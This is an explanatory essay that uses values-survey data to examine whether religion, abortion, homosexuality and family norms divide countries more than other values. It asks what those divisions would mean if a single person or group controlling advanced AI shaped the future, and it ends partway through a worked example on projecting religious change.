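# Religion, family and sexual norms as the values on which societies differ most

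## What values surveys ask and what a single controller would decide

Values surveys are opinion polls in which people in many countries answer the same questions about religion, family, morality and politics. Social scientists have run them on a large scale since the early 1980s. The results suggest that societies differ more on religion, women's roles, abortion and homosexuality than on most other values.

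Such disagreement is easier to live with while many states share power. A devout society and a secular one can each keep their own marriage laws, and a person unhappy in one may be able to move to the other. That would change if a person or group (a *controller*) gained enough power to decide how the whole future is run, for example by owning AI systems far more advanced than everyone else's. A controller's views on God, marriage and sex would affect everyone, including the billions who disagree.

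### Who runs the surveys and whom they reach

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded the World Values Survey (WVS) in 1981. National research teams conduct it in rounds called waves, seven of which are complete. In total, the survey has covered more than 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's people, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey (WVS)*. Each wave covers fewer countries. Wave 7, dated 2017 to 2022, surveyed 97,220 people in 66 countries and territories, according to the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science data archive. That is an average of roughly 1,500 people per country or territory.

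According to WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey*, each team needs a representative sample of adults aged 18 and over that covers at least 95% of the country's population, and interviewers normally visit people at home. Interviewers must read every question in the master questionnaire exactly as written and explain that no answer is right or wrong. The questionnaire also includes a promise of anonymity, but a respondent in a country that punishes homosexuality may still be careful about what they tell a stranger.

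The European Values Study (EVS) does similar work in Europe about every nine years and shares a core of questions with the WVS. In their latest completed waves, the two programmes together surveyed 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Researchers also merge the older files to study longer periods, which gives 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories between 1981 and 2022, according to the EVS's *New dataset versions*.

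Pooling all these answers does not produce a representative sample of humanity. A small country can contribute as many interviews as a huge one, and many countries are missing from any given wave. *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026) scores samples on how closely they match the make-up of the world's population, with higher scores for closer matches. On the mix of countries and religions, the WVS averages 0.30 over its seven waves. Global Dialogues, a far smaller survey with about 1,075 people per round, averages 0.50 because it recruits from nearly 60 countries at a time, compared with about 40 for the WVS. The WVS is therefore better suited to comparing national averages than to finding out what the average person thinks.

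The eighth wave of the World Values Survey began in January 2024, starting with Canada and Thailand. The World Values Survey (2025) announced plans to cover more than 80 countries by the end of 2026. No international data file from that wave appears to be out yet. The survey's list of downloads still ended with wave 7 in April 2026, and *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026), a paper from November, used waves 6 and 7, whose last interviews date from 2023. National teams see the new data before the public does, so some results may circulate early. The European Values Study is also collecting data. According to its *Survey 2026*, the first country started interviewing in December 2025 and others followed through 2026.

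Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling and research organisation, surveyed adults in 25 countries in the first half of 2025 (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026, *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad*). Outside the United States, the survey covered 28,333 adults. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 countries, mostly richer ones, and met them face to face in ten others, while Australians and most Americans answered online. The survey is newer than wave 7 but much narrower. It left out China, Russia and every Arab state, which matters a good deal for a study of religion and family.

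### Two ways of asking about right and wrong

In wave 7 of the World Values Survey, interviewers ask whether each of 19 actions "can always be justified, never be justified, or something in between", on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The actions include homosexuality, abortion, divorce and sex before marriage, as well as stealing, taking bribes, cheating on taxes, euthanasia, the death penalty and a man beating his wife. Researchers can therefore compare disagreement about sex with disagreement about theft or violence on the same scale.

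Averages on that scale can mislead. In wave 7, 17% of United States respondents chose 1 for homosexuality, another 17% chose 5 and 35% chose 10, according to the raw counts in IHSN's *Justifiable*, an entry in an international catalogue of survey data. The average is about 6.5, yet fewer than one in ten chose 6 or 7. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never justified* (2025) charts only the share who answer 1, which is easier to read but doesn't distinguish a 2 from a 10.

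Pew offers three answers where the WVS offers ten. It asks respondents whether they personally believe that a behaviour is "morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, or is it not a moral issue". The WVS scale has no equivalent of the last option. In Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 40% of Americans called using contraceptives morally acceptable and 51% called it not a moral issue. In most countries, interviewers also recorded "depends on the situation" if a respondent volunteered it, as 26% of Israelis and 20% of Poles did on abortion. Pew did not record that answer in Australia or the United States, and the American version used "morally wrong" instead of "morally unacceptable".

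Such details sometimes matter very little. Pew tested whether Americans answer differently about "homosexuality" and "homosexual behavior", and Miner's *How question wording affects polling on the morality of homosexuality* reports that they largely do not, though some subgroups may. Changing the whole form of the question can matter more. In Pew's 2025 survey, 39% of Americans called homosexuality morally wrong. In the WVS counts, 17% chose "never justifiable", and including everyone who answered 2, 3 or 4 raises the figure to only about a quarter. The years and interview methods differ, and the WVS counts lack the usual weighting, so the gap has more than one cause. But a person can think an act wrong and still hesitate to say that nothing could ever justify it. Comparisons between countries are safest when everyone has answered the same form of the question.

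### A map and two indices

The WVS questionnaire has more than 250 questions, and researchers often reduce the answers to a few scores. Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel developed the best-known example, the Inglehart-Welzel map, which plots each country on two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), one axis measures how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the other measures how free individuals are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. Welzel later built two indices, secular values and emancipative values, which measure related values with different questions.

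| Measure | What a high score means | One of its questions |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional versus secular-rational values (map axis) | Religion and deference to authority count for less | How important is God in your life, from 1 to 10? (A low answer raises the score.) |
| Survival versus self-expression values (map axis) | More individual autonomy, trust and tolerance | Can most people be trusted, or do you need to be very careful? |
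| Secular values (Welzel) | More distance from religious and other traditional authority | How often do you attend religious services? (Rare attendance raises the score.) |
| Emancipative values (Welzel) | More support for choice, equality and autonomy over obedience | Should men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce? (Disagreement raises the score.) |

*Inglehart's values*, a short list of the items behind the map, gives five for each axis. The traditional versus secular-rational axis combines the importance of God with views on abortion, national pride, respect for authority and the qualities people want in children, such as obedience or independence. The other axis combines happiness, trust, signing petitions, political priorities and views on homosexuality. Two countries that disagree sharply about God and sex will lie far apart on the map partly because Inglehart chose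 those questions for it. The map is therefore a useful summary of such disagreements, but not independent evidence that they are the largest.

Welzel's secular index measures more than a lack of religion. Its twelve questions also cover confidence in the army, the police and the courts, and tolerance of fare-dodging and tax cheating. A devout person who distrusts the police therefore scores as more secular than an equally devout person who trusts them. The emancipative index, also built from twelve questions, combines views on women's equality, on homosexuality, abortion and divorce, on children's independence, and on giving ordinary people more say.

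Researchers disagree about whether the same emancipative score means the same thing everywhere. The World Values Survey's *Constructing Indices for Secular and Emancipative Values* (2019) refers readers to Welzel's book *Freedom Rising* for tests of whether both indices are reliable and valid across cultures. Boris Sokolov, of the Higher School of Economics in St. Petersburg, found that the emancipative scale is not equivalent across countries and cultural zones, and that the index mixes several kinds of values. If Sokolov is right, two countries could reach the same score for different reasons, and a gap between two others could partly reflect differences in how answers to the questions correlate in each place. Answers to single questions can also be hard to compare, but readers can at least see what people were asked.

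The World Values Survey's 2023 announcement describes populations becoming more secular and self-expressive as they grow richer and better educated, and concludes that humanity is in the middle of "an emancipatory moral progression". The survey found the shift in values, but calling it moral progress is a judgment, and a religious believer could call the same shift decline.

### What would be lost under one controller

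If a controller's values shaped the future, how much of what everyone else cares about would be lost? William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have written essays on similar questions. The answer depends on whose values we use to judge the future. A future can be good by the values of secular Europeans and terrible by those of conservative Muslims or Catholics. Neither judgement shows which group is correct.

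A controller's nationality would be a weak guide to what it would decide on these issues. American answers on homosexuality cluster at both ends of the scale, and a controller would be one person or a small group from somewhere along it. The controller's own beliefs and its treatment of people who disagree matter more. These two factors can vary independently, which gives four kinds of controller.

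A *secular and tolerant* controller has no religion but leaves monasteries, mosque schools and strict religious communities alone. A *secular and enforcing* controller might forbid parents to teach their children a religion, or require every community to accept same-sex marriage, and might well see this as protecting rights rather than persecution. A *religious and tolerant* controller believes its faith is true and perhaps spends heavily on missionaries, but lets people reject it. A *religious and enforcing* controller writes its doctrine into law for everyone, including rules on whom people may marry, whether women may end a pregnancy and whether anyone may leave the faith.

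Real actors would fall somewhere between full tolerance and full enforcement. A controller might, for example, permit any form of worship but ban child marriage. Still, how much a controller tolerates matters a great deal. An atheist could probably live much as before under a religious controller who tolerated other ways of life, while a believer might lose almost everything that matters under a secular controller who enforced its own.

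Some people would still lose out under a tolerant controller, because many people have *external preferences*, or wishes about how others live. Someone who regards abortion as killing gets little comfort from being free not to have one, and someone who thinks a traditional community oppresses its women will not be satisfied with permission to live elsewhere. Children are a hard case for any tolerant controller, because if parents are free to raise them in a closed community, the children may have few ways to leave it.

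Surveys provide only part of the answer. A respondent's rating of 1 for homosexuality doesn't show how much the issue matters to them relative to others, or what they think the law should do. A few WVS questions come closer to distinguishing tolerance from enforcement, but each has a flaw for this purpose. One asks people to rate government by religious law without parties or elections, which a person might reject only because it lacks elections. Another asks whether it is essential to democracy that religious authorities ultimately interpret the laws. A respondent could consider this undemocratic and still want it. A third asks whether people agree that "The only acceptable religion is my religion", and plenty of people could agree without wanting to force their religion on anyone.

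## Whether religion, family and sex divide societies more than other values

Religion, family and sex could seem unusually divisive only because surveys ask about them so often. To test this, researchers have to compare answers to very different questions, such as how important God is, whether most people are honest, and whether competition is good for the economy. They mostly use two measures, which can rank the same topics in different orders.

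### How to measure disagreement between countries

The *spread between countries* is the standard deviation of the country averages, or roughly how far a typical country lies from the middle. For a question with two possible answers, let pᵢ be the share of people in country i who answer yes, and let p be the average of those shares over all the countries. Then:

spread = √( average of (pᵢ − p)² )

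People in most countries answer similarly if the spread is 5 percentage points, but with a spread of 25 points it would be normal for one country to be at 20% and another at 70%.

The spread is easy to picture, but it has two drawbacks. It is necessarily small on any question that nearly everyone in the world answers the same way. It also ignores disagreement within countries, which may be much larger than the differences between them.

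The *between-country share of variance*, which statisticians also call the intraclass correlation, deals with both problems. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Individuals' answers vary partly because country averages differ and partly because people in the same country disagree, and the measure shows how much of the total comes from the country averages:

between-country share = variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance within countries)

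For a yes-or-no question with countries weighted equally, the total variance is always p(1 − p), which makes the calculation short:

between-country share = spread² ÷ p(1 − p)

A between-country share of 0% means that every country has the same average, while 100% would mean that everybody agrees with their compatriots and all disagreement is between countries. If the share is 20%, two people from one randomly chosen country are 20% less likely to disagree with each other than two people whose countries are chosen separately at random.

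Population geneticists use the same ratio, called FST, to compare gene frequencies, and some psychologists have adopted it to measure the cultural distance between two countries. This distance combines answers on dozens of topics, so it shows which countries are far apart but not which topics separate them.

### Nine behaviours in 25 countries

Pew's 2025 survey asked about the morality of nine behaviours, and Evans and colleagues published the percentage of people in each country who called each one morally unacceptable. The table below applies both measures to those percentages, counting every country equally.

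| Behaviour | Average % calling it unacceptable | Lowest and highest country | Spread (points) | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 35 | 5 (Germany, Sweden) to 96 (Nigeria) | 27 | 33% |
| Having an abortion | 41 | 5 (Sweden) to 93 (Indonesia) | 25 | 26% |
| Drinking alcohol | 30 | 7 (Australia, Sweden) to 83 (Indonesia) | 21 | 20% |
| Using marijuana | 53 | 19 (Canada) to 91 (Indonesia) | 21 | 17% |
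| Getting a divorce | 19 | 4 (Sweden) to 65 (India) | 16 | 16% |
| Using contraceptives | 14 | 1 (Sweden) to 48 (India) | 13 | 15% |
| Gambling | 51 | 27 (Canada) to 89 (Indonesia) | 19 | 14% |
| Viewing pornography | 51 | 20 (Japan) to 85 (Indonesia, Nigeria) | 17 | 12% |
| Married people having an affair | 75 | 53 (France) to 92 (Indonesia, Turkey) | 10 | 6% |

*The averages, spreads and between-country shares are the author's own calculations. Pew did not ask about pornography in India, so that row covers 24 countries.*

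On average, 35.1% of people called homosexuality unacceptable, so the total variance is 0.351 × 0.649, or 0.228. The variance of the country percentages is 0.075, which is 33% of the total.

Homosexuality and abortion are the top two issues on both measures, but the order of the others depends on the measure. Gambling has a larger spread than divorce or contraception but a smaller between-country share. About half of all respondents object to gambling, so countries can differ widely, but people within countries differ even more. Objections to contraception are rare almost everywhere and come mostly from a few countries, such as India and Nigeria.

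Some sexual norms divide countries less than others. Majorities in all 25 countries condemn affairs, and the country averages lie closer together on affairs than on any other behaviour. Pornography has the second-smallest spread, so countries differ more on alcohol and marijuana than on either. Countries may agree more about affairs because an affair breaks a promise to a particular person, which people can object to whatever their religion. Objections to homosexuality and alcohol may depend more on accepting a particular religious or traditional rule.

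Most disagreement also lies within countries, even on homosexuality, where differences between countries account for 33% of it. If you picked two people at random from this set of countries, there would be a 46% chance that one of them called homosexuality unacceptable and the other did not. For two people from the same country, the chance would be 31%. For affairs, the two chances are almost the same, at 38% and 36%.

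That 31% is an average across very different countries. Two Germans or two Nigerians would disagree about homosexuality less than 10% of the time, because nearly everyone in Germany accepts it and nearly everyone in Nigeria rejects it. Two South Africans would disagree half the time. So although a controller's nationality is a weak guide to their view if they are American, it would be a much better one if they were Nigerian or Swedish. People who gain great power are hardly a random sample of their country, though.

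Some of the disagreement within countries is between men and women, or between people with different levels of education. In South Korea and Spain, women are 22 percentage points more likely than men to object to pornography, according to Evans and colleagues. That gap is about as large as the one between Canada and Turkey on the same question. In Mexico, 70% of adults without a secondary education object to marijuana, compared with 39% of those who have one.

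The yes-or-no calculation also treats every answer other than "morally unacceptable" as the same, which matters most for abortion in Israel, where so many people said it depends. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since Pew interviewed more than 1,000 people per country on average.

### How the choice of countries changes the ranking

A few countries have a large effect on these figures. Without Indonesia and Nigeria, the between-country share falls from 33% to 23% for homosexuality and from 26% to 20% for abortion. Homosexuality and abortion still rank first and second, but their lead over the other behaviours is much smaller. Including China, Russia and the Arab states, which Pew did not survey, could change the figures just as much.

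The order is different within Europe. Across the ten European countries in the survey, the spread is about 14 points for gambling, 11 for marijuana, 10 for homosexuality, 9 for affairs and 8 for abortion. Italians and Greeks object to gambling about twice as often as most other Europeans. The claim that homosexuality and abortion divide societies most therefore applies to the world as a whole, and need not hold among neighbouring countries with similar histories.

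Counting every country equally also gives Sweden's 11 million people the same weight as India's at least 1.4 billion. Weighting by population raises the average share who call homosexuality unacceptable from 35% to about 52%, and the share for abortion from 41% to about 60%, so both go from minority to majority views. (These are also the author's calculations, using rounded 2025 populations.)

Weighting by population also changes the ranking. Alcohol moves into first place, with a between-country share of about 29%, and homosexuality falls to 26%. The change is due almost entirely to India, which has about 40% of the people in the 25 countries and where 76% of people object to drinking. Without India, homosexuality is again far ahead, at about 41% compared with 25% for alcohol. The weighted ranking warrants caution because it depends so heavily on one country, especially since the survey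 leaves out China, the only other country of that size.

### Comparisons with other topics

All nine behaviours in Pew's survey are matters of personal conduct. Pew didn't ask whether theft, bribery or cheating on taxes is wrong, and the table doesn't cover views on the economy or trust in strangers. The survey can therefore show that homosexuality divides countries more than gambling does, but not that sex and religion divide them more than everything else.

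Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, made a much wider comparison. In their main analysis, they calculated the between-country share for 243 questions from wave 7 of the World Values Survey, using answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries. They then asked 20 people from English-speaking countries to sort the questions by subject, and kept only those on which at least 60% of the sorters agreed. The between-country share averaged 31% for questions about sexuality, 26% for religion, 17% each for corruption and migration, 13% for the economy, and 9% for science and technology.

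This is probably the best evidence that religion and sex divide societies more than most other topics. National samples of adults answered questions that were not chosen to make religion or sex stand out. The pattern also held when people were grouped by town, region or broad cultural zone instead of by country.

The results depend more on which countries take part. Palikot and colleagues repeated the analysis with the European Values Study added, which increased the sample to 147,260 people in 88 countries but left only 139 questions. The new results correlated only moderately with the old ones (0.60). Adding many European countries changes the results, much as leaving out Indonesia and Nigeria does in Pew's data.

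Under the survey's own headings, countries also differed a great deal over topics other than religion and sex, including social capital (a loose term for people's trust in and ties to one another) and attitudes to other groups, such as whom respondents would not want as neighbours. Part of this may reflect disagreement about religion and sex, because the list of unwanted neighbours includes homosexuals, unmarried couples and people of a different religion.

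The evidence that societies are unusually divided is weaker for family and women's roles than for religion and sex, at least when researchers average many questions together. People almost everywhere said family was important to them, and countries differed little over which qualities children should learn at home. Palikot and colleagues also counted gender among the subjects on which countries were fairly similar.

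### A survey built to find the largest differences

The World Values Survey is biased towards questions that interested its founders. Gerard Saucier, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, and his colleagues tried to avoid this by combining questions from many research traditions in *Cross-cultural differences in a global “survey of world views”* (Saucier, Kenner et al., 2015). In 2012 they surveyed 8,883 people online, nearly all of them students, in 33 countries that held about two-thirds of the world's population.

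The main analysis covered 281 items in 30 countries. For each item, the researchers calculated how much of the variation in answers was associated with the respondent's country, using the intraclass correlation and a related measure, eta-squared. The two measures gave similar results. The researchers repeated the analysis after adjusting for people's habits in using answer scales, such as agreeing with almost anything or avoiding the extremes. That adjustment probably removes some real differences too, so the true figures may lie between the two columns below.

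| Kind of question | Number of items | Average share linked to country | After adjusting for answering habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious practice and commitment | 5 | 34% | 26% |
| Ethnic nationalism | 4 | 23% | 18% |
| Everyday customs | 6 | 22% | 18% |
| Family values | 8 | 16% | 15% |
| Moral foundations | 22 | 12% | 11% |
| Individualism and collectivism | 16 | 10% | 8% |
| General values | 10 | 8% | 7% |
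| Personality | 40 | 7% | 7% |
| All items | 281 | 12% | 10% |

*Eta-squared averages from Saucier and colleagues, with selected groups of items.*

Countries differed most on religion, by a wide margin. Country accounted for 39% of the variation both in how often students attended religious meetings and in how often they prayed, meditated or studied scripture in private. It also accounted for 33% of the variation in whether they thought religion should play the most important role in civil affairs, a question close to asking what kind of authority they would want in charge.

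The result for family depends on the question. Four of the eight family items concerned traditional authority, such as whether the father should be the head of the family or handle the money. These averaged 20%, or 14% after the adjustment, which implies roughly 12% for the other four items, on closeness and obligations among relatives. These students disagreed more about who should be in charge of a family than about whether relatives should support one another. This fits the finding by Palikot and colleagues that the importance of family is nearly universal.

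Living arrangements varied even more. Country accounted for about 30% of the variation in whether children usually live with their parents until marriage, and in whether a mother sleeps beside her child well past age two. These items began with "In this society", so they asked students to describe the people around them rather than give their own opinions. Students in the same country were describing roughly the same place, so they could agree more easily, which may raise the share of variation that country explains. The figures show that family life differs from place to place, but not that people would object to each other's arrangements.

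The survey provides little support for the claim that sexual norms divide societies more than other values. Of its six items on everyday customs, only the one on sex didn't make the researchers' list of the 42 most divisive items. Nothing on that list concerned homosexuality or abortion. This doesn't contradict the much larger differences in the World Values Survey, because asking what people usually do is different from asking what they think is right.

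Ethnic nationalism came second, although it isn't in the usual list of religion, family and sex. The items concerned loyalty to ancestors and to their language and religion, and the sacredness of the homeland. The researchers suggested that such feelings may divide countries so strongly because they resemble religion. Others may prefer to treat nationalism as a separate divisive topic. If they are right, a controller who favoured one people over the rest could offend as many as one who favoured a religion.

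Saucier and colleagues discussed other explanations for their results. Questions about religion may be easier to translate or answer consistently than questions about general values. The two items with the largest differences were also the only two that asked how often people did something, and such answers are less open to interpretation than "agree" or "disagree". But other religious items used agreement scales and still showed large differences, so the form of the question can't fully explain the results.

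Using students could have biased the estimated differences between countries in either direction. Students around the world may resemble one another more than their parents do, which would make the estimates too small. But students may also be highly secular in some countries and highly religious in others, even though most older people in both are religious, which would make the estimates too large. Nationally representative samples give similar results for religion, which suggests that the bias is modest.

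### Why people with similar values still disagree

In *Whence differences in value priorities?* (2011), the psychologists Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They examined how much people agree about which values matter most, using three separate sources of data: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples of 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey answers from 84,887 people in 62 countries. All three showed more consensus than disagreement across countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to autonomy, good relationships and competence. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that the evidence refutes strong claims that culture determines people's values.

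The two studies' results differ mostly because they asked different kinds of questions. Schwartz's questionnaires ask people how important broad aims are to them, such as security, kindness, tradition or freedom to make one's own choices, but not whether abortion is wrong. The two studies agree where they overlap. Saucier and colleagues included ten items on Schwartz's broad values, and country accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the answers. They also noted that in the World Values Survey data used by Fischer and Schwartz, country accounted for 30% of the variation in the importance of God, a higher share than for other kinds of content.

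A Nigerian and a Swede may both count kindness and family among their most important values, yet disagree about whether two men should be able to marry. They may even both appeal to kindness, if the Swede thinks it means accepting the couple and the Nigerian thinks it means warning them against a sin.

An optimist could say that the disagreement is mostly about facts, such as whether God exists and has forbidden certain acts. If people came to agree on those facts, their shared values might lead them to similar rules, and a wise controller could look for those rules without taking sides. A pessimist could reply that nobody knows how to settle such questions to everyone's satisfaction, and that broad values such as kindness win wide agreement only because people can interpret them so differently.

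The surveys can't settle that argument because none of them measures what people would think after learning more. They do suggest that knowing a controller's general values would help little in predicting how others would judge its rule. A controller could sincerely care about family, kindness and security, as most people do, and still write marriage laws that would be terrible by the standards of billions of people.

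The choice of measure also matters. Fischer and Schwartz thought conformity, meaning obedience and respect for rules, was the only broad value that members of a culture might well share. Many rules about religion and sex rest on obedience to God, parents or tradition, so some of the disagreement over specific norms may come from different views about obedience rather than different beliefs about the facts. That would count somewhat against the optimist.

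### Democracy and sex in Western and Muslim countries

The best-known claim that sex divides societies more than politics does came from a debate about Islam. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in the 1990s that future conflicts would occur mainly between civilisations, which he defined largely by religion. He thought the West differed most clearly from the Muslim and Orthodox Christian worlds in its commitment to representative democracy and the ideas behind it, such as individual rights and the separation of church and state.

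The political scientists Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart (2002), in *Islam & the West*, used World Values Survey answers from 1995 to 2001 to compare 75 societies, nine of them mostly Muslim. They sorted the societies into Huntington's civilisations and compared average answers on politics with those on gender and sex. If Huntington was right, the gap between Western and Muslim societies should have been widest on democracy.

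They found the reverse. The figures below come from the University of Michigan's *Attitudes toward sex, not democracy, divide the West and Islam* (2003), which summarised survey results from 1995–1996 and 2000–2002.

| Opinion | Western societies | Muslim societies |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy is better than any other form of government, despite its problems | 86% | 87% |
| Rejects a powerful leader who ignores elections | 61% | 61% |
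| Rejects the claim that democracies are indecisive and bad at keeping order | 68% | 68% |
| Supports gender equality | 82% | 55% |
| Tolerates divorce to some degree | 60% | 35% |
| Tolerates abortion to some degree | 48% | 25% |
| Tolerates homosexuality to some degree | 53% | 12% |

The two groups of societies differ by at most one point on each question about democracy, but by 23 to 41 points on each question about gender and sex. The authors write that the divide "involves Eros far more than Demos", meaning love and sex far more than government by the people.

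The similarity on democracy may be less impressive than it looks, because "democracy" is a broad and popular word that people can approve of while disagreeing about what it involves. Inglehart and Norris (2003) warned in *The True Clash of Civilizations* that lip service to democracy is not the same as accepting its basic norms. In Albania, Egypt, Bangladesh, Azerbaijan, Indonesia, Morocco and Turkey, between 92% and 99% of people endorsed democratic institutions, compared with 89% in the United States. These people probably did not all have the same institutions in mind. The questions about sex, by contrast, concerned particular acts, so part of the result may come from comparing a vague political idea with specific sexual norms.

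Societies differ more when the political questions are more specific, especially when they involve religion. In the same surveys, 88% of Egyptians and 83% of Iranians agreed that politicians who do not believe in God are unfit for office. But so did 71% of people in the mostly Catholic Philippines, 60% in Uganda, 52% in Venezuela and about two-fifths of Americans. Norris and Inglehart therefore concluded that views on religious leadership separate the West from many other societies, not only Muslim ones.

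Inglehart and Norris found that Muslim countries were, on the whole, the least tolerant of homosexuality, but that many former Soviet states ranked about as low. In China, which has had an officially atheist government since 1949, 92% of people said that homosexuality was never justifiable, almost as many as in Iran (94%). A secular population is therefore not always sexually liberal, and a secular controller wouldn't necessarily be liberal either.

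These surveys are more than 20 years old, and averages for whole civilisations hide differences between countries. Inglehart and Norris observed that relatively industrialised Muslim societies such as Turkey shared the views of other new democracies on gender and sex. Pew's 2025 figures, which are based on a different question, do not fit neatly with a divide between Islam and the West, since 80% of people in both Turkey and mostly Christian Kenya considered homosexuality unacceptable. If a secular controller introduced same-sex marriage everywhere, many of the strongest objections would come from African Christians.

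## How religious the world is and is projected to become

How many people would share a controller's religion, or lack of one, depends on what researchers measure. They usually measure at least four things. *Affiliation* is the religion a person names when asked. *Belief* is what the person thinks is true, such as that God exists. *Practice* is what the person does, such as praying or attending services, and *importance* is how much religion matters in the person's life. The last three make up religiosity, which can be low in someone who names a religion and high in someone who names none.

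### Four measures that can give different answers

Countries differ enormously in religious identity, belief, practice and the importance people give religion. More than 99% of Iranians identify as Muslim in their national census, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* for its 2025 study of world religion. In China, only 10% of people identified with any religion in 2020. Pew surveys published in 2025 found that more than eight in ten Indonesians thought there was definitely or probably a life after death, compared with about four in ten Swedes. The widest comparison of practice and importance comes from Pew's *The Age Gap in Religion Around the World* (2018). It found that 96% of Afghans said they prayed every day, compared with 1% of people in China, and 98% of Ethiopians called religion very important in their lives, compared with 3% in China.

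Within a country, the share of people with a religious affiliation can also differ from the share who consider religion important. About 70% of Americans had a religious affiliation in 2020. But in Gallup's *Drop in U.S. Religiosity Among Largest in World* (2025), 49% of American adults said religion was an important part of their daily life, down from 66% ten years earlier.

In China, the gap between affiliation and belief is large enough to change the figures for the whole world. Chinese surveys usually ask about *zongjiao*, a word that people take to mean organised religion and don't generally use for popular rituals such as making offerings to deities. Pew originally combined questions about identity, belief and practice, and concluded that 52% of Chinese people were unaffiliated in 2010. *Why we revised our estimates for 2010* (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues, 2025) explains that Pew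 later used only zongjiao identity, to match its approach elsewhere, which raised the figure to 87%. This change in method alone moved well over 400 million people into the unaffiliated category. According to *Measuring religion in China*, a 2023 Pew report, the share of Chinese people who are religious in some way ranges from under 10% to over 50%, depending on the source.

Affiliation figures can also overstate how religious people are. Pew counts people as Christian if they say they are, whether or not they believe in God or go to church. The research group GAMAAN argues that fear of the state affects how Iranians answer official questions, and in its anonymous online surveys a considerable share of Iranians do not identify as Muslim. Those surveys don't use random samples and no other organisation has replicated them, so the true figure is unclear.

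Religiosity is usually a more useful measure than religious affiliation for judging a controller. If a secular controller closed places of worship, a Chinese villager who makes offerings to local gods but tells interviewers she has no religion would lose something, while a Dane who calls himself Lutheran but never thinks about it might hardly notice.

### The world's religions in 2020

Comparable figures for the whole world exist only for religious affiliation. The most thorough come from Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025), which drew on more than 2,700 censuses, surveys and other sources for 201 countries and territories. The shares below are from Pew's *Appendix B* (2025).

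| Group | People in 2020 | Share in 2010 | Share in 2020 | Change in number | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christians | 2.27 billion | 30.6% | 28.8% | +122 million | Many people left, which outweighed fairly high fertility |
| Muslims | 2.02 billion | 23.9% | 25.6% | +347 million | Young population and high fertility |
| Religiously unaffiliated | 1.9 billion | 23.3% | 24.2% | +270 million | Many people joined, mostly former Christians |
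| Hindus | 1.2 billion | 15.0% | 14.9% | +126 million | Average fertility and little switching |
| Buddhists | 324 million | 4.9% | 4.1% | −19 million | Older population, low fertility and people leaving |
| Other religions | About 170 million | 2.2% | 2.2% | Kept pace with the world | Varies by religion |
| Jews | 14.8 million | 0.2% | 0.2% | +1 million | Average fertility but an older population |

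The world's population grew by about 12% over the decade. The number of Muslims grew by about 20% and the number of Christians by about 6%.

No group, religious or unaffiliated, makes up 30% of humanity, so a controller of any religion or none would share its affiliation with only a minority of people. Most people are not used to that, since about 80% live in a country where most others belong to the same broad religious group as they do.

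Religious switching explains most of the Christian decline. Pew Research Center's *Factors driving religious change, 2010-2020* compares the religion in which adults aged 18 to 54 grew up with the one they name now. For every 100 who grew up Christian, 17.1 had left and 5.5 others had joined, a net loss of 11.6. For every 100 who grew up with no religion, 7.5 had taken one up and 24.2 others had become unaffiliated, a net gain of 16.7. Buddhism had a net loss of 9.8 per 100 raised Buddhist. Only about one in 100 people raised Muslim or Hindu had left their religion, and a similar number had joined.

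The figure for people leaving Islam may be too low. Pew had no switching data for 84 countries and territories, including Saudi Arabia, and assumed that nobody there had changed religion. Nearly a fifth of Muslim adults lived in those places. Some governments forbid people to leave Islam, and those who have left secretly have good reason not to tell an interviewer.

Births increased the number of Christians relative to the unaffiliated. Pew estimated that in 2010–2015, Muslim women had an average of 3.1 children, Christian women 2.7 and unaffiliated women 1.7. The unaffiliated also had the smallest share of members under 15 in 2010, at 19%, compared with 35% for Muslims.

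The unaffiliated are an old population, even though young people are often the ones leaving religion, because 67% of the unaffiliated live in China, which is ageing. Within China, Japan and most countries in Europe and the Americas, unaffiliated people are younger on average than religious people. Outside China, about one person in ten is unaffiliated (a calculation from Pew's figures). The United States, at 30%, is much less religious by this measure than the rest of the world outside China. This matters because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading AI systems.

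### How demographers project religious change

Demographers usually project populations with the *cohort-component method*, which follows each age group (or cohort) through time. Pew and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research institute in Austria, adapted it for religion. They work through each country in roughly the following way:

1. Divide the current population by age, sex and religion.
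2. Apply death rates to each group. Women aged 20 to 24, for example, become women aged 25 to 29 five years later, minus those who have died.
3. Add immigrants and subtract emigrants, using past migration to estimate their religions.
4. Move people between religions at the rates found in surveys.
5. Multiply the number of women in each age group from 15 to 49 by that group's birth rate, and give each baby its mother's religion.
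6. Repeat the steps for the next period, then add up the countries.

For one age group in one religion, the calculation over a five-year period is:

people at the end = people at the start × survival rate + immigrants − emigrants + joiners − leavers

The method accounts for the delay between a fall in fertility and a fall in population, which fertility rates alone don't show. China's fertility fell below replacement level (about 2.1 children per woman) in the early 1990s, but its population didn't start shrinking until three decades later, because it still had so many people of childbearing age. A religious group with a young population can likewise keep growing for decades after its members start having small families.

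Some of the inputs to Pew's projections are weak. No global data show how life expectancy differs between religious groups within a country, so Pew uses the same figure for all of them. There is also little evidence on how often parents don't pass on their religion. Two lapsed Catholics who still call themselves Catholic may raise a child with no religion, but the model would count the child as Catholic from birth.

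### When switching cancels out higher fertility

To see how births and switching interact, suppose a society has 600 religious and 400 secular adults, with women making up half of each group. Religious women have 2.4 children on average and secular women have 1.6. The next generation then consists of 300 × 2.4 = 720 children with religious mothers and 200 × 1.6 = 320 with secular mothers. If nobody switched, the religious share would rise from 60% to 69% in one generation.

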